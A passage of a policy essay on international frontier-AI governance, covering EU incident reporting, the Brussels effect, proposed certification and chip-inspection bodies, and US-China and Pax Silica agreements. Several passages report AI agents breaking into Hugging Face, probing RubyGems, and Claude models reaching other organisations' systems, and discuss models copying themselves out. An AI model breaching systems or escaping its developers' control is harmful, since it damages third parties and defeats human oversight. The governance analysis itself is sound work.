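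Even a single law can leave a developer unsure what to report. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies told the European Commission about their July incidents before announcing them publicly. OpenAI did not formally report that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Independent researchers revealed that case in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw in the site. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the AI Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) considers the Hugging Face break-in reportable but warns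 that future incidents may not be.

The EU also has two reporting duties, one for frontier models and another for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission (2025) covered the second duty in separate draft guidance. Once the high-risk rules start in December 2027, the company that trained a model and a company that built a product on it could both have to report a fault in that model.

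Most of these differences come from recent choices rather than incompatible legal traditions. No constitution requires New York to set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents or California to set a 15-day one, and legislators could change either. The European Commission already tries to align its reporting rules with an OECD framework where it can. A sensible developer would probably keep one file on the incident and extract a report for each authority, which is inconvenient but not a serious expense.

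The limits on each authority's power are harder to change than the deadlines, and would remain even if every deadline were the same. European regulators have to show that the AI Act applies to a test inside an American company, and AISI cannot demand a report until Parliament passes a law.

### Markets and the Brussels effect

Companies sometimes reduce these differences by following the strictest rules everywhere. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) calls this the de facto Brussels effect. A company that has already changed a product for the EU finds it cheaper to sell the same version elsewhere. In the de jure version, other governments copy the EU's law. Siegmann and Anderljung thought both were likely for parts of the AI Act, then still a proposal.

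They expected the de facto effect to be stronger when the EU market is too large to abandon, the EU's rules are stricter than others in some respect, and regulators have enough expertise to write workable rules. They also expected it to depend on customers continuing to buy even if compliance makes a product more expensive or less capable, and on two versions being costly to maintain, especially if the developer would need to separate them early in development.

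Frontier models meet the last condition well. Training one costs so much that a developer would hardly train a second for Europe, and the results of a test for dangerous abilities apply wherever the company sells the model. But companies that signed the Code of Practice may already have been doing much of what it requires, as Anthropic said it was with SB 53. The influence may therefore have run mostly from the companies to the European rules. Stronger evidence of European influence would be a safeguard that a developer introduced because of the code and then applied in countries that did not require it.

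Siegmann and Anderljung expected a particularly strong effect on American companies with "high-risk" products, such as medical devices and some systems for managing workers. They estimated that high-risk products made up 5–15% of the EU's AI market. Nobody can check the predicted effect yet because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules.

The de jure prediction has had mixed results so far. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the United States was less likely than China to copy the EU, and American legislators have mostly copied one another. For example, the draft that became the FRONTIER Act borrowed California's safety frameworks. Siegmann and Anderljung also mentioned this possibility in 2022, calling it a "California Effect". The UK has not copied the AI Act, despite its closeness to the EU market.

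The paper considered a "Washington Effect" unlikely because the United States was unlikely to pass stricter laws than the EU, and it has passed none at federal level. But in June, US export controls led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, without any new law. The difficulty of keeping two groups of users apart was expected to spread European rules, but in this case it spread an American one within hours or days. The effect lasted less than three weeks, so it is a poor comparison with permanent regulation, but it showed that a developer's home government can act much faster than a large market can.

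The United States has also used trade to resist European rules. In November 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, tied any cut in the 50% tariffs on European steel and aluminium to the EU weakening two laws, on digital competition and online platforms. The Commission vice-president Teresa Ribera called this blackmail. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Thrown under the omnibus* argues that the EU made itself more vulnerable to such pressure by proposing to soften its digital rules, because Washington then asked for more.

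American pressure does not seem to have caused the delay to the AI Act. The Commission had already proposed the delay when Lutnick made that demand, and he was asking for changes to other laws. Trade tensions earlier that year may still have made the Commission more cautious. European businesses were also demanding relief, and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had told her commissioners to cut administrative burdens by at least 25%, and by 35% for small and medium-sized companies. She was responding partly to a 2024 report on competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank.

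The final law was also less of a retreat than either side might have expected. The Council approved it in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI* (De Smedt, 2026) explains that the political agreement behind it strengthened the AI Office, restored some safeguards for sensitive personal data and gave companies less time to start labelling AI-generated content. Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, dismissed the changes as "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and said that Brussels had mainly gained time.

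Governments may also weaken rules to attract or keep companies. Draghi's report blamed red tape and fragmented regulation for part of Europe's weak competitiveness. The European Council on Foreign Relations puts more weight on barriers within the EU's own market and on European savings that flow to the United States. Both could be true, but if the second explanation matters more, weakening the AI Act would remove some protections without bringing Europe many new companies.

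California is one test of the fear that regulation drives AI companies away. When the legislature passed SB 53, the Chamber of Progress warned that young companies might build elsewhere. In 2026 the state nevertheless attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). These figures do not show that regulation is harmless, because SB 53 is a light law and California had engineers, universities and investors long before it passed. A country trying to attract its first large AI company has much less reason to expect developers to accept its rules.

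### Different aims, and different readings of the same evidence

The White House and California responded to the same break-in with different aims. The White House mainly wanted to keep American companies ahead of China, while California Attorney General Bonta wanted OpenAI to answer for what it had done. The day after OpenAI signed the White House accord, Bonta announced that he had subpoenaed the company over its models' conduct. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that Governor Newsom had recently ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents.

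The EU has a different combination of aims. The safety chapter of its code opens with a commitment to improve the internal market and promote the uptake of trustworthy, human-centred AI (Samwald and colleagues). The British institute concentrates on security, and developing countries at the UN gave priority to acquiring AI skills and computing power. Better evidence about the models would not settle whether to publish test results, because a government that cares most about security might reasonably keep its tests classified, while one that cares most about public trust would want them published.

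Governments and companies also disagree about what the evidence means. Bonta described the Hugging Face break-in as the predictable result of a culture at OpenAI that put growth before safety. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified. A court should make OpenAI pay if Bonta is right, but if OpenAI is right, the whole industry needs common standards, which would achieve more than punishing one company.

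Anthropic's experience gives some support to both. After the break-in, the company checked more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three in which Claude models had reached other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. So the problem was not unique to OpenAI. But Anthropic's models got out because somebody had misconfigured a test environment, which is the kind of carelessness that a lawsuit might discourage.

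Some governments have good reason to doubt that the available evidence applies to them. The UN panel reports that research on AI's effects comes mainly from rich, English-speaking settings. Models are also more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little digital text. A test in English could therefore miss a fraud in East Africa that uses a local language and a mobile payment service. A ministry there might ask for its own tests before accepting an American or British result, even if it considers the testers competent.

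More research in more places would narrow these disagreements, but some would remain. The UK did not pass a frontier AI law even though its ministers have had AISI's results since 2023, while California passed one without a comparable institute of its own.

### When different rules help, and when they don't

Differences between governments' rules can be useful. Nobody knows which rules make frontier AI safer, so a single worldwide rule might spread a mistake to every country. With several rules, governments can learn from one another's results. Comparing those results would reveal little about safety itself, though, because the same few developers have to follow both the EU's rules and the American ones.

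Incident reporting is a better subject for research because the same incident can be reported to several authorities. After a few years, researchers could check whether New York's 72-hour deadline led to earlier warnings than California's 15-day deadline or only to less complete reports. They could also see which incidents met one definition but not another. They would need access to reports that companies and officials usually keep confidential, and nobody has announced a plan to provide it.

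Different laws also provide a backup, since a developer that finds a gap in one may still be subject to another. If a European court decided that the AI Act does not cover accidents during testing, the ruling would not affect Bonta's nuisance claim in California.

Regulatory experiments are harder to justify when their failure would harm people in other countries. If a country's light rule on deepfakes fails, its own residents suffer most and can vote to change it. But if a country tries a light rule on testing and an AI agent escapes onto the internet, countries with strict rules may suffer just as much. For such dangers, governments need to know how the others will respond when something goes wrong, though they do not need identical laws.

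*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, March 2026) argues that hardly anyone has prepared for prevention to fail. Leading developers' safety policies set out when a company will stop and add safeguards, but they focus on preventing a disaster within that company. They contain little about how it would work with governments, cloud providers or competitors if prevention failed. In a crisis, these organisations might have their most important conversations for the first time, without knowing how the others make decisions.

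Mengesha explains the gap as a public-goods problem. Everyone benefits if the world can respond quickly, but a company that slows down or pays for emergency capacity bears the cost itself, so each company has a reason to leave the work to others. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments modelled on climate change, players could avoid a catastrophe by contributing enough money to a common fund. When they did not know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. AI developers and governments face similar uncertainty because they don't know where the danger point is.

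One existing policy could even encourage a race. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's proposals allow the company to lower a safeguard if a competitor reaches the same level of capability without that safeguard. This is understandable for a company that would otherwise fall behind, but the same kind of choice leaves both players in the two-country game with 1 instead of 3.

The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of a company's systems. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Officials would compare the plans to find gaps, such as every company assuming that a cloud provider would shut the model down when no cloud provider had planned to. An organisation with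 a good plan might get easier access to government contracts, and one that failed to act on its plan might forfeit a bond.

The idea suits governments that disagree, because they can exchange plans without first agreeing on how likely a disaster is. Other fields have similar arrangements. The International Health Regulations require governments to report certain outbreaks within a set time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency gives countries a common vocabulary for the severity of nuclear accidents. AI incidents are harder to classify, as Mengesha acknowledges, because a hacking incident can turn into a biosafety problem.

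A written plan does not guarantee action, and companies would resist publishing commitments that limited their freedom in a crisis or revealed to competitors how they would react. Governments might be even more reluctant. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for notifying each other of an incident, but neither has said publicly what it would do after being notified. Wilkinson and colleagues think rapid progress on global governance may become possible only after a crisis. The Hugging Face break-in, which did limited damage, led to separate responses in Brussels, Sacramento and Washington, and the registry does not yet exist.

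## International bodies and agreements: what researchers proposed and governments accepted

Besides a registry of emergency plans, researchers have proposed international bodies that would set common rules for frontier AI. Some of these bodies could cut a country off from trade in AI if it broke the rules. Governments have signed several international agreements since 2023, but none lets an international inspector into a frontier developer's offices.

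### One institution or several?

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of environmental, trade and security agreements to ask whether one central body would govern AI better than many separate ones. A central body carries more political weight. It also makes participation easier, since a ministry with two AI experts can follow one set of negotiations but not ten. However, central bodies are slow to act and hard to reform. They also have to choose between including more countries and requiring more of each, because a treaty that needs every major country's signature usually ends up with weaker requirements.

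Cihon, Maas and Kemp thought that neither a central body nor fragmented governance was always better. A well-designed central body with a coherent set of problems could help, but a badly designed one might be worse than fragmentation because governments would struggle to replace it.

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, started from the work that needs doing and described four kinds of institution:

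- A Commission on Frontier AI would help experts reach a consensus on risks and opportunities, as the IPCC does for climate change.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set safety standards, help countries to adopt them and possibly monitor compliance.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would give more countries access to advanced AI.
- An AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together, with enough computing power and access to models to do safety research on a large scale.

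These institutions depend on American and Chinese consent to very different degrees. A commission can work without either government's approval, as the UN's scientific panel has shown since the United States voted against its membership. A safety project needs companies in those two countries to share their models. Without the two countries, a governance organisation could write standards but could hardly monitor frontier AI. The Collaborative has a different problem, because wider access to the technology also helps people who want to misuse it.

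### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) worked out in detail how a standards organisation might get countries to comply. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, they proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would work roughly as follows, with an invented rule on reporting incidents as the example:

1. The organisation adopts a minimum standard, such as a duty on developers to report serious incidents to their regulator within 72 hours.
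2. Each member country writes the standard into its own law and gives a regulator the job of enforcing it.
3. The organisation audits the country's law and regulator, and certifies the country if both are good enough. It does not audit any developer.
4. Members refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country. They can also stop exporting specialised chips to it.

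A developer in an uncertified country would lose foreign customers, which would give it a reason to ask its own government for stricter rules. The plan also does without foreign inspectors, which governments are most likely to refuse. But the organisation would then depend on national regulators to find out what companies are doing.

Trager (2026) returned to the idea in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December. He sees little hope that the United States and China will soon agree on a binding treaty about the pace of AI development, and proposes a standards body that governments could set up within months with only a declaration by leaders or ministers. Members might ban the release of models that pose serious biological risks, require outside safety tests, and allow AI to develop its own successors only if the process is strictly supervised and people can stop it.

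The new version covers verification in more detail. The standards body would collect data from the companies that supply computing power for frontier models, and leading developers would agree to share information with it directly. Trager argues that adoption would be easy to check, since anyone can read US laws and executive orders to see whether developers must report incidents.

That is true of adoption but not of enforcement. If a country passed an excellent law but gave its regulator no staff, the data on computing power would reveal only part of what the regulator had missed. For example, a cloud provider's records might show a large training run but would not show a faulty safety test.

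### Inspecting the chips

Belfield would rely much more on inspection. National rules would first require developers to notify their government before a frontier training run, and might later require its approval. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national regimes. A Secure Chips Agreement would bar countries without a certified regime from importing the most advanced chips. The last of the four institutions would be a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies train frontier models at heavily guarded sites.

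The chips make verification possible. Each would have a unique identity in a registry, and auditors would check at random that its owner still had it. Auditors could also send a chip a cryptographic challenge, a small problem that it can solve in time only if it is idle. If an owner declared 100,000 chips idle but secretly used 1,000 of them, an auditor who challenged 300 at random would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one busy chip.

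Real data centres rarely leave expensive chips idle, though, and the challenge does not show what a busy chip is doing. That protects companies' secrets, but an auditor could not tell whether a chip was serving customers or training a new model. Auditors would need other evidence, such as usage reports they could compare with what they found on site.

Belfield's plan assumes that frontier AI will continue to need huge amounts of hardware. He calculates that a training run in 2030 could require tens of millions of chips like Nvidia's H100 and five gigawatts of power, about as much as the largest nuclear power plants supply. A site that size would be hard to hide. He acknowledges that the case for his institutions would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power or developers could spread training across many small sites.

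In 2024, Belfield described frontier AI regulation as government policy in the United States, China, the EU and the UK. The United States has since revoked its order and the UK never passed a law, so the proposed international agency would now have fewer national regimes to harmonise.

Access to chips is also a weaker incentive than it was. In November, Trump told reporters that if the United States did not sell chips to China, the Chinese would make their own (KJZZ). Threatening to withhold chips works even less well against the United States, whose companies design the most advanced ones, though they depend on foreign factories and machines.

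### Nuclear power, aviation and banking

All these designs borrow from older institutions. The Carnegie Endowment has complained that writers on AI seldom check whether their analogies fit, and this criticism applies to some of the designs more than to others.

The nuclear analogy fits AI hardware well. Belfield points out that between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Advanced chips should therefore be easier for inspectors to track than nuclear equipment. But inspectors can't treat a finished model like enriched uranium, because a thief can copy it without removing the original. Inspection would therefore be most useful before and during training.

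A more serious difficulty is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers it recognises, including the United States and China, voluntarily accept inspectors at some civilian sites. An AI treaty that exempted the same five countries would therefore not require inspections in the United States or China, which build most frontier models.

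The history of nuclear cooperation also suggests that agreement may come late. In *Why the U.S. and China can’t hit the brakes on AI*, Kwang-hyung Lee notes that Washington and Moscow began to cooperate only once it was clear that their weapons could destroy both sides. He finds some hope in China's domestic politics, because a government that puts social stability first has its own reasons to control AI that could hack state institutions or spread disinformation.

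Aviation is the closest match for the certification plan. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and other governments can refuse entry to airlines from a country with poor supervision. An airline has to land in a foreign country to do business there, so a ban is hard to evade, but an AI developer can serve foreign users over the internet. Governments could still bar banks, hospitals and cloud companies from buying an uncertified model, but they would have more trouble stopping individuals from using it.

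Aviation regulators also know more about what works, because they have investigated crashes for decades and written the lessons into their standards. The UN panel could not say with confidence how effective existing AI instruments are, so an AI standards body might certify countries for following rules that do little good. Trager would answer that the body can change its standards quickly after each incident.

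His preferred model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering. It began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 declaration, and adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the September 2001 attacks. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. The FATF puts countries with weak controls on a grey or black list. Banks then often stop doing business in the blacklisted countries, because a bank that mishandles a risky client could face fines of billions of dollars or lose the relationships it needs to clear payments in dollars.

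The FATF shows that a body without inspectors or a treaty can change what governments do, but its record with powerful countries is less encouraging. In 2016 its evaluators rated the United States non-compliant on identifying the real owners of companies, yet the FATF never put the country on one of its lists. China did not join until 2007, 18 years after the FATF was founded. The FATF gets much of its power from the dollar, which nearly every international bank needs and which the United States controls. An AI body would need the same kind of power over the United States itself.

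Trager thinks other countries could supply it. The Netherlands could withhold its chip-making machines from a listed country, Germany its optical equipment and South Korea its memory chips. Carrying out such threats would hurt these countries themselves, so they would probably be more willing to act against a small country than against the United States.

Trager expects the United States and China to join, especially if their trading partners do. This seems optimistic about the United States. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump has said the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

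Other researchers would start without the United States and China. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) proposes that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members open their combined markets only to companies that accept safety tests before release and independent audits. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a related call for closer coordination and an international AI agency. The market-access plan doesn't need US or Chinese approval, but it depends on the participants staying united if a developer or its government threatens to cut them off.

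### What governments have signed

The actual agreements are easier to compare side by side.

| Agreement | Whom does it bind? | To what? | With what check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI summits, 2023–2026** | Nobody in law; governments sign declarations and companies make promises | Governments agree to cooperate; companies promise to set limits on dangerous capabilities | Companies publish their own safety frameworks |
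| **Council of Europe convention, 2024** | Governments that ratify it | Keeping the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | National oversight, and reports to a conference of the parties |
| **G7 Hiroshima process, 2023** | Nobody in law; companies volunteer | A code of conduct with 11 actions, including testing and reporting | Companies describe their own practices and the OECD publishes the answers |
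| **US-China agreement, September 2026** | The two governments, politically | Setting up a channel for AI incidents and holding a regular dialogue | None announced |
| **San Francisco Declaration, November 2026** | Ten governments, politically | Protecting AI supply chains and setting up working groups | None |

The summits have brought in the most governments, including the US and China. China signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, which the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called a "big success". Later that month, China stayed out of a US-led declaration on the military use of AI that 45 countries joined (South China Morning Post's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*). Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought Beijing probably supported many of the declaration's proposals but did not want to join an American initiative.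 If he was right, China may care as much about who convenes an agreement as about what it contains.

At the 2024 Seoul summit, leading developers promised to state the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. This is the summits' most specific promise, but each company chooses its own level. By September 2026, nine of the 12 leading companies had set thresholds for extra caution, with no common benchmark, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026).

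The later summits moved away from safety. The United States and the UK refused to sign the 2025 Paris declaration, which China signed. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 focused on access to AI and economic development, and also ended in a voluntary declaration. The next summit is in Geneva in June 2027.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, produced the only treaty in the table. The United States, the UK and the EU were among the first to sign its convention on AI when it opened in September 2024. A government must also ratify the convention to be bound by its duties, and the convention could come into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members.

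A government that ratifies the convention still has considerable freedom. It must apply the rules to public authorities but can choose other ways to deal with private companies, and the treaty does not cover national defence. Research and development is also mostly exempt, unless a test could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception might cover a test from which an AI agent escapes, although the drafters were thinking more about discrimination and surveillance.

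The Hiroshima process deals more directly with frontier AI. The G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced systems in October 2023, and since 2025 the OECD has collected companies' answers to a questionnaire on how they apply it. The common questionnaire makes the answers comparable, but the OECD does not examine the models, so it cannot tell from the answers when a company describes a weak test as a strong one. About 50 countries, including the United Arab Emirates, support the process through a Friends Group, according to an editorial in The National.

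### The US-China incident channel

The September agreement between the United States and China is the only one in the table specifically about telling another government when something goes wrong. In New York the weekend before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed an AI incident reporting system to Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. The White House and China's official news agency then announced the communication channel and the AI dialogue in similar words, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

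Neither government explained at the time what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it. Trump said he and Xi had not spent much time on AI, and had mostly talked about his preference for the term "super intelligence".

The channel was still not working in mid-November. The two sides relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, sources told Reuters (VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026)). Bessent had said on 10 November that the two countries also expected to exchange good practice on pre-release testing of advanced models (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

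The obvious precedent is the hotline Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It was useful because each government controlled its own missiles and knew their status. AI incidents happen inside companies, so a government may not be able to report them because nobody has told it about them.

American developers have no federal duty to report incidents or dangerous capabilities, and the White House accord does not ask them to. Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin, writing in Delo, consider this a more urgent problem than the channel itself. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company in July, the White House would have had to learn of it from OpenAI or the victim.

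The Chinese government has much more power over its companies than the US government does, but divides it among several agencies. Some of these agencies lack technical staff, while many of the country's best experts work at private research institutes that can't demand access to a model. Lee and Hedlin want China to combine official powers with technical expertise, perhaps through a task force. In the United States, they want compulsory testing and independent auditors chosen and paid by an industry association or government agency. Each government could make its changes without waiting for the other.

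Open-weight models make the channel harder to run because developers cannot monitor them after release. The Chinese developer Z.ai and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI are preparing a scheme that would sort models into three zones. Developers could release green models in full and yellow ones in stages, starting with vetted researchers, but would hold back red ones until a review was complete. A government that knew about a red model could tell the other side about it before an incident happened.

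Bessent's remarks to CNBC are the only public evidence of the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions, since no written statement after the talks included it. The US and China had already agreed in November 2024 not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. There is no known way to verify either understanding, and it is hard to imagine either military accepting one.

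### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November, three days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the UK. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow.

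The signatories agreed that they want to protect sensitive technologies that hostile actors could steal or acquire, and infrastructure such as ports, energy and data networks, according to the declaration as reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They also resolved to set up working groups, and the five proposed groups would cover innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure hubs, and security and resilience. The declaration does not require anyone to test a model or report an incident, and it has no procedure for checking whether a signatory has acted.

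Leaving out safety rules fits the initiative's purpose. In June, 35 countries signed an earlier Pax Silica declaration on AI opportunity. Pax Silica's founder, the American official Jacob Helberg, said at the time that governments should not see AI mainly "through the lens of restriction" (The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026)). He also presents the initiative as an American alternative to projects such as the UN's Global Digital Compact, according to XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*.

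The European Commission joined Pax Silica that month (CNA's *EU joins US-led 'Pax Silica' on securing AI, chip supply chains*). It could do so without changing the AI Act because membership adds no rules on models. This makes such a coalition easy to enlarge, much as Cihon, Maas and Kemp would have predicted, but also limits what it can achieve.

China's foreign ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by opposing "closed, exclusive groupings". Beijing has practical reasons to be suspicious, since Washington tightened its controls on Chinese access to AI chips the day after the signing. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* expect China to respond to any further restrictions with its own. The United States is using access to chips, the main incentive in Belfield's plan, to stay ahead of China. If Washington later offered chips in return for safety inspections, Beijing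 might well see the inspections as another way to hold it back.

### How far the agreements match the proposals

The designs share five functions, and governments have accepted them very unevenly.

| Function | Does an international body do it? | What is missing? |
|---|---|---|
| **Assess** | Yes: the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report | A right to see companies' models and internal test results |
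| **Set standards** | In part: the Hiroshima code, the Council of Europe convention and the network of government institutes | A specific standard for frontier models that both the United States and China have adopted |
| **Certify** | No | A body that judges whether a country supervises its developers properly |
| **Verify** | No; a few national authorities test models | Inspectors, or shared data on who uses large amounts of computing power |
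| **Enforce** | No; the EU has fines and the United States has export controls | A consequence that several countries have agreed to impose together |

The link between proposal and institution is best documented for assessment, because the UN created its panel after its own advisory body recommended one. The evidence that academic research influenced the panel is weaker. Ho and colleagues described a similar commission in 2023, and one of them, Bengio, co-chairs the panel. But the advisory body could have taken the idea from the IPCC, as Ho and colleagues did.

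Belfield wanted the network of institutes to grow into an agency that monitored whether countries kept to agreed safeguards. Its members have instead concentrated on methods of measurement, which such an agency would need but which do not oblige anyone to accept inspections.

The US-China channel resembles several proposals, but one was published too late to be its source. The article in The Korea Times called for incident monitoring and crisis protocols on 23 September, after Bessent had raised the idea with He. MacCarthy and Schonander's July proposal, *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, is a more likely source. It recommended that the two countries exchange model-testing methods without making binding commitments, which is close to what Bessent announced in November.

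But MacCarthy and Schonander also wanted technical experts to lead the talks and to keep them separate from other disputes. Bessent and He led the first round as part of the two countries' trade negotiations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Officials may have used part of the proposal, or they may have settled on the least demanding form of cooperation without help from researchers.

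The San Francisco Declaration resembles the certification plans mainly in its membership. Several of the countries that Trager would ask to withhold equipment, including Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands, already belong to Pax Silica. They could use it to make exports conditional on safety rules, and one of the proposed working groups deals with security. But they joined to protect their supplies from rivals, at the invitation of a government that does not want new restrictions on AI. China is not a member, so it would see any safety condition the group adopted as another American export control.

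Trager's standards body would need only a paragraph in a declaration to get started, like the one that created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), not a treaty. Governments could agree to such a declaration at the G20 summit in Miami this month, where Trump and Xi are due to meet again, or in Geneva in June, when many more governments will be present.
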